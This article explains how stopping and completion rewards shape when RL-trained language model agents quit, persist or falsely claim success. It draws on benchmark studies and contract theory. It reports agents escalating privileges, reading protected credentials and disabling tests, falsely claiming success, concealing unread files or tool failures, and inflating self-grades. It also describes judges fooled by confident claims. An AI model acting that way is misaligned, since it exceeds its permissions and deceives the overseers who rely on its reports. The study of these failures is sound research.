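# Tying an AI agent's reward for finishing or stopping to verified milestones

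## What is a stopping reward, and how can it go wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score for the result, and an algorithm then adjusts the program to make high scores more likely. Developers use this method to train language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands, editing files or searching the web. At some point the agent has to stop and hand in what it has. The stopping reward is the reward it receives at that moment, whatever it has achieved. The size of this reward affects when the agent stops and what it reports about its work.

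### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

At each step, the agent observes its environment, such as a file system or a web page, and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that links what it has seen to what it does. The environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is often zero. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training changes the policy to raise the average return. In a language model, the policy is the network, and the actions are the words and commands it produces.

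Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours finishing sooner, and a fixed penalty for every step has a similar effect.

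An agent receives no more reward once an episode ends, so if it can choose when to stop, it must weigh the reward for stopping now against the reward it can expect from continuing, minus any penalties. A task may have milestones, which are intermediate states that someone can describe in advance and check. The verifier is whatever does the checking, such as a set of tests, a program that reads the state of the environment, another model acting as judge, or a person. The stopping reward, S(m), is what the agent gets for stopping when the verifier has confirmed m milestones. The completion reward, G, is what the agent gets if the episode ends and the verifier accepts the task as finished.

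In classic reinforcement learning problems, the environment ends the episode, for example when a robot falls over or a player wins the game. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model's response instead ends when the model emits a special end marker, so the length of the episode is an output of the policy. An agent with tools similarly ends its work by calling a "finish" command or writing that it is done. These signals are very easy to produce. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) notes that a model can emit the word DONE without identifying any observation that supports its final claims.

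### Three endings and three failures

An agent can end an episode by claiming completion or by making an honest stop, which is a true report that the task is unfinished or that nobody in its position could finish it. If it does neither, the training software cuts it off when its budget runs out. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test for coding agents that includes all three endings. The agents can call `task_complete`, with or without a flag to admit that they could not verify the result. In half of the runs, they can also call `escalate_to_human` to file a ticket describing the obstacle. Each run ends after at most 80 steps.

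Being cut off by a time limit is different from stopping. *Gymnasium* (2024), a software library for building training environments, calls an ending "termination" if it depends on the state the agent has reached and "truncation" if it depends on a time limit. Time limits can also distort behaviour. According to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent may learn to take more risks as a fixed limit approaches, because nothing beyond the limit counts toward its return.

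An agent quits early when it ends a task that an acceptable amount of further work would probably have finished. For example, it might hand a repair back to its user after a temporary fault that a retry would have cleared. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can judge their own budgets, uses the term "false abort" for stopping a run that would have succeeded, and "false continue" for failing to stop one that goes on to fail.

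Over-persistence means continuing after the evidence shows that the agent cannot finish. It is narrower than a false continue because the agent must already have that evidence. In one test run, Chen and colleagues asked an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program whose source folder was read-only and belonged to the system administrator. Within five steps, the agent had seen its edit fail, checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions, which was enough to establish that it needed outside help. It then retried the edit, tried to gain administrator rights and to read protected credentials, and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when the budget ran out.

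False completion means ending with a claim of success that the state of the task contradicts. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined agents that move about and handle objects, and recorded separately whether an agent had reached the goal and whether it said so. Across ten models, between 65 and 88 percent of false success reports came when the agent had made exactly zero progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test on long command-line tasks, found 14 near misses, in which the agent stopped with a partial-credit score of 0.75 or more but failed the hidden verifier. A pass-or-fail score treats both kinds of run the same, although an agent that has misjudged the last tenth of a job probably needs different training from one that has done none of it.

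### Moving a service to a new database

Suppose an agent has to move a service to a new database, and the job has four milestones: converting the schema (the description of how the tables fit together), copying the data, getting the tests to pass, and switching the traffic over. Each attempt at the next milestone reduces the agent's reward by 0.02 and succeeds with probability 0.25. The agent receives a reward of G = 1 when its completed job is accepted, and there is no discounting.

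On average, the agent needs four attempts for each milestone, which deducts 0.08 from its reward. The whole job takes 16 attempts on average, for a total deduction of 0.32, so an agent that works honestly from the start can expect to keep 0.68. Once it has completed three milestones, it can expect 0.92 from that point on. If the budget allowed only 20 attempts, about 23 runs in 100 would run out by chance before finishing, so running out of budget does not by itself prove that a task is hopeless.

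If every ending earns the same reward, the agent does best by quitting before its first attempt. An agent that stops at once keeps the full reward, while one that finishes the job ends up with 0.32 less after deductions for its work. Doubling the reward doesn't help, because the agent gets the larger amount whether or not it finishes. Only a reward that rises fast enough with progress can counter this incentive to quit. Some researchers would use the incentive deliberately, in agents designed to seek shutdown.

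*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) studied the same incentive in small grid worlds. Agents learned from an expert's demonstrations, and a second network scored how expert-like each step looked. One common version of this score is always negative, so the agent does best by ending the episode quickly. In the simpler worlds, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, agents learned the task even when the score carried no information about the expert. They settled on poor policies in worlds where the episode could also end without the task being completed. In one of these, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed. A score that is always positive has the opposite effect, giving the agent a reason never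 to finish. Jena and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised case, looping just short of the goal earns more reward than reaching it whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62.

Rewarding only completion looks much better. Quitting at the start now earns 0 and honest work earns 0.68, so the agent works. The difficulty arises when the task may be impossible. Suppose the agent is working on the last milestone, switching the traffic, and there is a one in ten chance that it can never do so because it lacks a permission, which no error message reveals. After ten failures in a row, the chance that the milestone is reachable has fallen to about one in three. Another attempt then succeeds with a probability of roughly 0.08, so its expected reward is still four times the 0.02 penalty for making it. A reward-maximising agent gives up only after the seventeenth failure. Whether that is too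 late depends on whether the penalty is large enough to reflect the burden each attempt places on the people who run the service. With no penalty, the agent would have no reason to stop before the budget ran out.

At least one published reward rule does not penalize extra steps by an agent that has not finished its task. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a language model to plan chemical syntheses by working back from a target molecule to simple building blocks. A complete route earns 1.0 minus some deductions, and an incomplete one normally earns −1.0, with no partial credit. One deduction is 0.02 for each call to a prediction model beyond the twentieth, up to a total of 0.3. This deduction applies only to completed routes, so an agent that has found no route loses no reward by making another call. It would also gain none by reporting that it is stuck.

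Rewarding only completion also gives an agent a reason to claim success falsely if the verifier can make mistakes. If the verifier accepts one false claim in twenty and a rejected claim carries no penalty, an agent that has given up on the migration earns 0.05 on average by claiming success and 0 by stopping honestly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) traces overclaiming to training signals of this kind, which do not separate doing the work from reporting it done. It suggests that the evaluator may have rewarded convincing summaries because it could not tell the two apart. Alternatively, the training tasks may have taken so little effort that the models always did the work they reported, so no example showed the difference.

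The last rule gives 0.25 for each milestone that the agent says it has reached. This rewards partial progress only if the agent is truthful. An agent that announces all four milestones in its first message gets 1 without doing any work, compared with 0.68 for doing the work. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, ran a simple version of this experiment. They had two small language models answer questions and then grade their own answers, and in one condition the grade was the reward. On a summarising task, the reward of Llama-3.1-8B rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external score as the reward, accuracy reached about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade did not affect its reward, it still overrated its summaries, though by less (0.55 compared with 0.92). Some of the inflation is therefore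 overconfidence, which a better reward rule would not remove. The effect was also much weaker on tasks with clear answers, and Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Both models are far smaller than those now used as agents, so the direction of the result is more likely to hold for current agents than its size.

### A builder paid in stages

Economists studied these difficulties long before anyone trained an AI agent. Contract theory, a part of economics, studies how one party, the principal, should pay another, the agent, for work that the principal cannot fully observe. A familiar example is a builder who receives part of the price of a house when the foundations are in, part when the walls are up, and so on. The owner, who is the principal, is not on the site all day, and once the concrete has set she cannot see how carefully the builder laid the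 steel inside it. She can pay only on results or on reports, a problem economists call moral hazard.

The example in Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, fits a single stage of the house. The stage can turn out worthless, passable or good, and is then worth 0, 1 or 7 to the owner. The builder has a choice of three levels of effort:

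| The builder's effort | Cost to him | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Worthless |
| Casual | 1 | Passable or good, with equal chances |
| Hard | 2 | Good five times in six, otherwise passable |

Suppose the owner pays 1 for a passable stage and 3 for a good one. Casual work leaves the builder with 1 on average and hard work with two thirds, so he works casually. Now suppose she pays 3 for a good stage and nothing for a passable one. Both levels of effort leave him with 0.5. The usual assumption is that he settles a tie in her favour, so he works hard (a slightly higher payment for a good stage would break the tie the same way). The owner's average gain rises from 2 to 3.5. The second contract is incentive compatible, meaning that no other behaviour pays him better than the one she wants. It works because she no longer pays for a passable stage, which matters to anyone who plans to reward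 an AI agent for partial progress.

The builder's 0.5 is a rent, the amount he earns above the least he would have accepted, which here is the 0 he gets for staying at home. He earns it because of limited liability, the rule that the owner can pay him as little as 0 but cannot charge him. Without that rule, she could sell him the stage for 4 in advance and let him keep the full value of the result. He would then work hard and earn no rent, and she would get 4 instead of the 3.5 she gets from the best contract under limited liability.

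Stage payments also work only if the owner can tell when a stage is complete. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, list construction, defence procurement and software among the projects that move through stages, and note that sponsors of complex projects often have only the word of the agent doing the work for how far it has come. They cite a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners had encountered false reports, mostly in estimates and status updates. A designer who relies on an AI agent to report its own milestones has the same problem.

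Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's pay for every action in every state of the world, and a reward function likewise assigns a value to every combination of state and action. In practice both have gaps, for similar reasons. Nobody can think of every contingency, drafting takes effort, and some of what matters can't be verified. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) still uses the comparison, treating the language model as the agent in a principal's design problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note one difference that affects how far results about paid workers apply to training, which is that human workers have their own aims, whereas the designer sets an AI system's aims. But they argue that a conflict of interest returns as soon as the stated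 reward departs from what the designer wants.

They also point out that law, custom and conscience fill gaps in human contracts. A worker paid only to carry boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in her way. The robot in their example, which is rewarded only for moving boxes, knocks the vase over. The terms of the database migration have the same kind of gap. They do not mention the old database, so the agent could delete it at any point without losing any reward.

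## How often do agents stop too early, too late or on a false claim?

To tell whether an agent stopped at the wrong moment, researchers need to know what more work would have achieved. The final score doesn't show this, because an agent that gave up at the first error and one that kept working until its budget ran out both get zero. Some researchers have therefore blocked tasks on purpose, so that they know further work is useless. Others have compared runs of the same model on the same task where one stopped and another continued. The resulting percentages can't be compared directly, because some are shares of all runs and others are shares of only failed runs or only claims of success.

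### Carrying on after the evidence is complete

Chen and colleagues built their test, ImpasseBench, from 102 software repairs that an agent can normally complete. They injected one of twelve faults into each run, except for a set of clean runs used for comparison. Six of the faults are lasting barriers that only someone outside can remove, such as a read-only disk. Two are temporary and clear if the agent tries again. The other four either prevent a repair from being tested or give the agent a bug that is already gone. Eight models produced 19,371 runs.

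Chen and colleagues wrote a card for each fault, hidden from the agent, that lists the evidence needed to establish the problem. A program compares every command and its output with the card and marks the first step at which the list is complete. For the administrator's read-only folder described earlier, a refused edit plus either an ownership check or a refused change of permissions is enough. If the agent loses its connection to the machine, the card requires three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two. The marked step shows that the agent had been shown the evidence, but not that it drew the right conclusion or that every possible workaround had failed.

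With a lasting barrier, 98.6 percent of runs reached the marked step, typically within the first ten steps. Even so, 33.5 percent of them went on to use all 80 steps, compared with 1.5 percent of runs on clean tasks. Agents made an average of 38.9 more calls after the evidence was complete.

Every agent could hand in its work marked as unverified, but only half of the runs offered the tool for filing a ticket with a human. Chen and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs in which the evidence was complete both with and without the tool. The share that ran into the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, and the average number of later calls fell to 17.5. The effect varied greatly between models:

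| Model | Hit the limit without the tool | Hit the limit with the tool | Filed a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
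| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

The tool came with an instruction to hand over lasting problems, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from the instruction's. Agents with the tool also made fewer unsafe requests, such as guessing an administrator's password or reading protected credentials. The share of runs with such a request after the marked step fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent, though shorter runs give agents less opportunity to make one.

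The tool also introduced some premature handoffs. In one of the temporary faults, the machine refused two calls and then worked normally. Ten of the 816 runs with the tool ended in a ticket and no repair, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. In all ten, the first refused call came from the file editor. Another 14 runs by these two models began with the same editor failure but carried on. All 14 produced a repair, and eight of those repairs passed the hidden tests. Terra's success rate across the two temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent.

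Agents exhausted their budgets 1,168 fewer times and lost only ten repairs, but ImpasseBench has three times as many lasting barriers as temporary faults. The trade-off would be less favourable in a workplace where most errors clear on a retry.

A ticket also has to be useful to whoever receives it. According to a model judge, nearly all tickets included the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7 percent left out some of what the agent had already done.

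Some agents work until their budget runs out, regardless of what they have found. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that search for information and judge each result as they go. If the prompt stated a budget and the source kept failing, the agents answered when the budget ran out. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their calls to the failing source, but did not make them more successful. The experiments included small models such as Qwen3-8B, so larger models may use the evidence better.

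Agents can also keep working after they have solved a task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved a coding agent's work after every step and later ran the official tests on each version. In successful runs by Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps came after the first correct version, depending on the model and the set of tasks. For two newer commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 36 and 54 percent.

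The agent had already finished the task when it took these extra steps, so they don't count as over-persistence. They weren't all wasted either, because the agent never sees the official tests and spent about half or more of the steps running its own checks. Across the settings that Cim and colleagues examined, the first edit was already correct in 38 to 82 percent of the runs that ever reached a correct version, so an agent that always stopped after its first edit would miss many later successes. But continuing is also risky. In 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and ended with a failing one.

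### Stopping while there is more to gain

The clearest case of an agent stopping too early comes from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects. An agent built on Qwen3.7-max wrote down a hypothesis and a way to refute it, then announced that it was stopping and asked for its next instruction after about 65 seconds, without running any experiments. It received zero reward, although it had reported its progress accurately.

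Most early stops are harder to judge because nobody sees what the agent would have done next. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) approaches this by comparing repeated runs on two benchmarks where agents submit work, receive a score and try to improve it. On AutoLab, which has 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, seven models produced 665 usable runs. The agent chose to stop in 65.6 percent of them, after a median of 32 percent of the budget. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour cap, 77.4 percent of runs ended early.

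For each early ending, Zheng and colleagues looked for runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and were still going. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Both benchmarks keep an agent's best submission, so trying and failing to improve could not lower its score. The runs that continued may have differed in ways the matching missed, such as already having a promising idea. Closer matching on AutoLab still left a gain of at least 4.7 points. These tasks have no fixed point of completion, so whether a run stopped too early depends on what the remaining hours would have cost.

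The agents do not seem to have considered that downside. They checked the clock in only about one in ten AutoLab runs. They tended to stop just after submitting something, even though that last submission was a new best only 26 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for earlier submissions in the same runs. Agents claimed completion in their final message in 86.7 percent of the runs they chose to end.

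*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turned 47 real cases of patient advocacy, such as getting a new walker paid for and delivered, into simulated tasks with a definite end. The agent must deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Before testing, a program confirmed that each case had a safe solution. Fourteen models made 1,974 runs, of which 1,053 left at least one required outcome undone. The agent declared the case finished in 71 percent of these incomplete runs and reached the limit of 150 actions in only 21 percent.

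That 71 percent is best read as an upper limit on early quitting, because the agent might not have found the existing solution by working longer. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified list of steps, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for one and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for the other. Many agents may therefore have stopped because they could not work out what to do next. A higher reward for continuing would keep such an agent working but would not help it work out the next step, such as whom to call.

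Any rule that ends hopeless runs sooner will also end some that would have succeeded. *BAGEN* tests the simplest such rule, which stops a run as soon as the agent predicts that it cannot finish. The rule saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that failed runs would have used, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most and also wrongly stopped the most runs, at 6.6 percent.

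### Claims that the record contradicts

Measuring false completion requires a record that does not depend on the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses such records from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. An agent ends its work by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program separately checks whether the apps are in the right state. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written either status, it had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8 percent.

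The figure covers only failures. It excludes runs that ended without a status, and two of the four agent designs, because those designs always wrote "success" when they finished. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old. Advani also examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by newer models on another benchmark, tau2-bench. The agent falsely claimed success at the end of 36 percent of failures, or about 6 percent of all runs. It did so in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 48 percent of failed retail tasks, but in 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that independent checking discourages false claims, though the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes.

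If developers use another model as the verifier, it has to catch these claims. Advani gave three model judges the list of calls that each AppWorld agent had made and asked whether the agent had completed its task. Advani measured the judges by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen run from a comparison group. The best judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and only after a reminder that calls that only read data cannot complete a task that requires a change. According to Advani, the judges took a long and busy list of calls as a sign of completion. Typical false successes contained many calls that read data and few or none that changed anything.

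The AppWorld result is weaker evidence against the judges than it appears. It compared false successes with honest failures, so no agent in either group had completed its task, and a perfect judge that answered "no" every time would also have scored 0.5. Scores far below 0.5 are stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27, so it usually rated the false successes as more convincing than the honest failures.

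On tau2-bench, Advani tested how well judges could tell false successes from real ones, which is the more useful comparison. None of the five judges scored above 0.64, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher without the last message (0.64) than with it (0.58). A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.83. A training run that relied on judges like these would often give the completion reward for a confident false claim.

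Agents also make false claims on tasks that they could have completed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted within the models' working memory, and nothing was broken. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs.

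Most of these incomplete reviews were misleading. In 52.8 percent of them, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. In the rest, it admitted the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5 explicitly claimed a full review in all of its misleading reviews, while Grok 4.6 seldom did so but left the gap unmentioned in 66 percent of its incomplete reviews. A reward that penalised only explicit false claims would miss most of Grok 4.6's misleading reviews.

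The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for runs that had opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to helper agents led to more complete reviews, yet for every model tested, at least 83 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading. The researchers chose five demanding review tasks because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates cannot be generalized to all agents' work.

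Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents report when something prevents them from following instructions. They wrote 200 tasks with broken tools or mismatched sources and gave them to 11 models, including GPT-5, which also judged the answers.

| Obstacle | What the judge counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
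| The file lacks the information needed | Answering without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one lies beside it | Answering from the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% |
| | Inventing the file | 22.3% |
| The file to be downloaded does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% |
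| | Inventing the file | 45.0% |

The wording of the task greatly affected how often models reported failures. In further tests on three of the models, Guo and colleagues removed the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice between listed options. Kimi K2's rate of unreported failures fell from 95.0 to 72.5 percent, and the other two models' rates fell by 35 and 40 points. Explicitly telling the models not to guess and to report problems reduced the rates by 33 to 48 points, but the models still concealed the failure in at least a quarter of their answers.

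An agent may also claim completion repeatedly within one run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 long command-line tasks, with a three-hour limit on each. Whenever an agent claimed to be done, the software checked the result and sent the agent back to work if the result failed. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, made its first claim after a median of seven minutes. In runs where it never solved the task, it claimed completion an average of 24 times.

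Across all models, 92 percent of claims came in runs that never passed. This is a share of claims, so a few runs with repeated claims can contribute many of them. In this test, an agent lost little except time when a claim was rejected, and it learned that the work was not finished. Agents may therefore have made some of the repeated claims just to check whether the work would pass.

### Is the training reward the cause?

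Chen and colleagues think training that rewards completion causes over-persistence and led to events such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. This explanation fits their results, but they tested already trained models and never varied the reward. The ticket tool greatly changed Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour without retraining, so the model's past rewards can't be the only explanation for its behaviour, although they might explain why it needed the tool.

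Comparisons between models don't settle the question either. GPT-5.6 Terra never exhausted its budget on a blocked task and Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always did, but the two differ in size, training data and much else besides their rewards. Guo and colleagues suggest two causes for concealed failures, though they tested neither. One is training that favours answers which look helpful and complete. The other is that a failed tool often returns only a short error message, which an agent can treat as a minor glitch.

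*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* leaves testing whether rewards cause false claims outside its scope. It cites OpenAI's account of its earlier model o3, which blames false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing those claims by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. The improvement may not have carried over to tasks an agent can finish, or the reward may have been only part of the problem.

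A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same tools, change only the stopping reward, and compare when each copy stops and what it claims. Africa and Ting's experiment came close to this design, but its models answered single questions and did not have to decide when to stop.

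## How must the reward rise with progress?

Before training, a designer can work out how a reward-maximising agent would respond to a given stopping reward S(m). The response depends mainly on how much this reward rises from one milestone to the next, rather than on its size.

### The smallest increase that keeps an agent working

Suppose an agent has reached m milestones and would receive S(m) for stopping now. It could instead make one more attempt, which costs h and reaches the next milestone with probability p, and then stop whatever happens. On average that gives it

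S(m) + p[S(m+1) − S(m)] − h.

The extra attempt is at least as good as stopping when

S(m+1) − S(m) ≥ h/p.

In the database migration, h is 0.02 and p is 0.25, so each milestone must raise the stopping reward by at least 0.08, the average cost of reaching it. A reward that rises in equal steps from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 per milestone, well above this minimum. Adding the same bonus to every ending, finished or not, doesn't change the increases, so it doesn't affect when the agent stops.

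The condition covers only the next milestone, but later milestones can give the agent a further reason to continue. If only completion earns a reward, the first three milestones add nothing and fail the condition, yet the agent still works because finishing the whole job leaves it with 0.68 on average. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. To check whether the agent will finish, the designer must compare S(m) with the completion reward minus the expected cost of all the remaining work. In the migration, the ceiling on the stopping reward is therefore 0.68 at the start and 0.76, 0.84 and 0.92 after one, two and three milestones. If the designer pays 0.9 as soon as the agent has copied the data, the reward exceeds the ceiling. The agent stops there because it keeps 0.74 after its costs, which is more than it would keep by finishing.

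The same inequality also gives a rule for persistence. An agent that looks one step ahead stops once p falls below h divided by the increase on offer. Take the earlier case in which the agent has reached three milestones and there is a one in ten chance that a missing permission makes the last one impossible. Each failure makes the impossible case more likely, so the agent needs a larger increase to justify another try:

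| Failures in a row | Chance that the next attempt works | Smallest increase that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.24 |
| 15 | 2.7% | 0.75 |
| 17 | 1.6% | 1.26 |

The rule is exact here, because no milestone comes after this one and the odds only get worse. An increase of 0.08, which was just enough when the agent knew the task was possible, no longer justifies even the first attempt. With equal steps of 0.25, the agent gives up after the eleventh failure, compared with the seventeenth when only completion is rewarded. Stopping at eleven saves six useless attempts when the task is impossible, but it abandons about 4 percent of possible tasks, compared with less than 1 percent when stopping at seventeen.

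Which of these is better depends on what a partly finished job is worth. In *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018), a planner who cares about total value continues as long as the chance of success per unit of effort, multiplied by the value of the finished project, covers the cost of that effort. An agent makes the same choice if the increase in its reward equals the increase in value and h equals the true cost of an attempt. If the owner of the service has no use for a migration that stops before the traffic switch, the last milestone is worth the full 1 to her, and an agent that gets 0.25 for it gives up too soon. If the converted schema and the copied data are useful on their own, partial credit and the earlier stop are both right. Raising the reward for stopping after three milestones lowers what the agent can gain from the fourth, unless the designer also raises the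 completion reward.

The required increase is larger when an agent gains something merely by carrying on. In the simplest model that Green and Taylor analyse, a project needs a single breakthrough. An agent who works achieves it at a rate λ, while an agent who shirks takes a private benefit φ per unit of time, for example by spending the project's money on himself. To keep him working, the principal must offer a reward for the breakthrough of at least

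U + φ/λ,

where U is what the agent could still expect to gain if the project went on. The second term is the continuous-time version of h/p. The first compensates him for ending an arrangement that he profits from. With φ = 0.02 and λ = 0.25, the smallest sufficient reward is 0.08 at the deadline, but it is 0.48 when 20 units of time remain. An AI agent that earns a small positive score for every step it stays active is in a similar position, like the looping agent in Jena and colleagues' calculation.

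### When the agent discounts later rewards

Discounting can cause early quitting even if attempts are free. Suppose each attempt takes one step and the agent collects its stopping reward only when it stops. Trying once more and then stopping is worth γ{S(m) + p[S(m+1) − S(m)]}, which is at least S(m) when

p[S(m+1) − S(m)] ≥ S(m)(1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, each milestone must raise the reward by about 10 percent. A penalty for each attempt sets a fixed minimum increase, but with discounting the minimum grows with the reward the agent could already collect. A flat bonus for ending the episode, which is harmless when there is only an attempt penalty, therefore encourages quitting under discounting, because it raises S(m) without raising the increases between milestones.

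Equal steps can fail this test on a long task. Suppose a job has 20 milestones and each adds 0.05 to the stopping reward. Reaching the tenth milestone raises the reward by 11 percent, but reaching the eleventh raises it by 10 percent, just short of the 10.1 percent the agent needs. Every later step is a smaller percentage increase, so the agent does best by stopping halfway with a reward of 0.5.

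The designer could prevent this by raising the completion reward from 1 to about 1.31, which is enough to make the agent continue from the tenth milestone to the end. A simpler remedy is to give the agent each 0.05 reward when it reaches the milestone. Stopping then earns it nothing more, so it has no reason to stop.

If the objective has no discounting, length penalty or other deduction for continuing, the condition becomes p[S(m+1) − S(m)] ≥ 0. Any reward that never falls as the agent makes progress satisfies it, so nothing in the objective favours quitting. If an agent trained on such an objective still quits early, the designer has to look for another cause, such as the agent underestimating its chances or not knowing what to try next. The agent also has no reason to abandon a hopeless task, since the persistence threshold is zero when further attempts don't reduce the reward.

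### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Rewarding an agent when it reaches a milestone can also speed up learning. An agent that receives a single reward after hundreds of actions has little information about which ones helped. Reward shaping addresses this by adding intermediate rewards, but poorly chosen ones can teach the agent behavior its designers didn't intend.

In a classic example from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm set out to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

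Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example in which the agent loses 1 for each step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. The agent can repeat this forever, so without discounting it earns more by never reaching the goal. If each backward step also loses the extra 3, the round trip loses 2, the same as with no extra reward.

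Rewarding each milestone only once also stops the circling. But even a one-time bonus can change which course of action the agent prefers, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. In the migration, a bonus of 0.25 for each milestone, which the agent keeps whatever happens next, has the same effect as a stopping reward of 0.25 per milestone reached.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

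γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) considers giving each state a score and adding a reward at each step equal to the new state's discounted score minus the old state's score. It proved that the same policies are best with or without these extra rewards. It also showed that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

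The proof works by comparing the actions open to the agent in a given state. The shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The effect over a whole episode is easier to see by adding up the extra rewards. If the episode passes through states s_0, s_1 and so on to s_T, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

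Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, leaving

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

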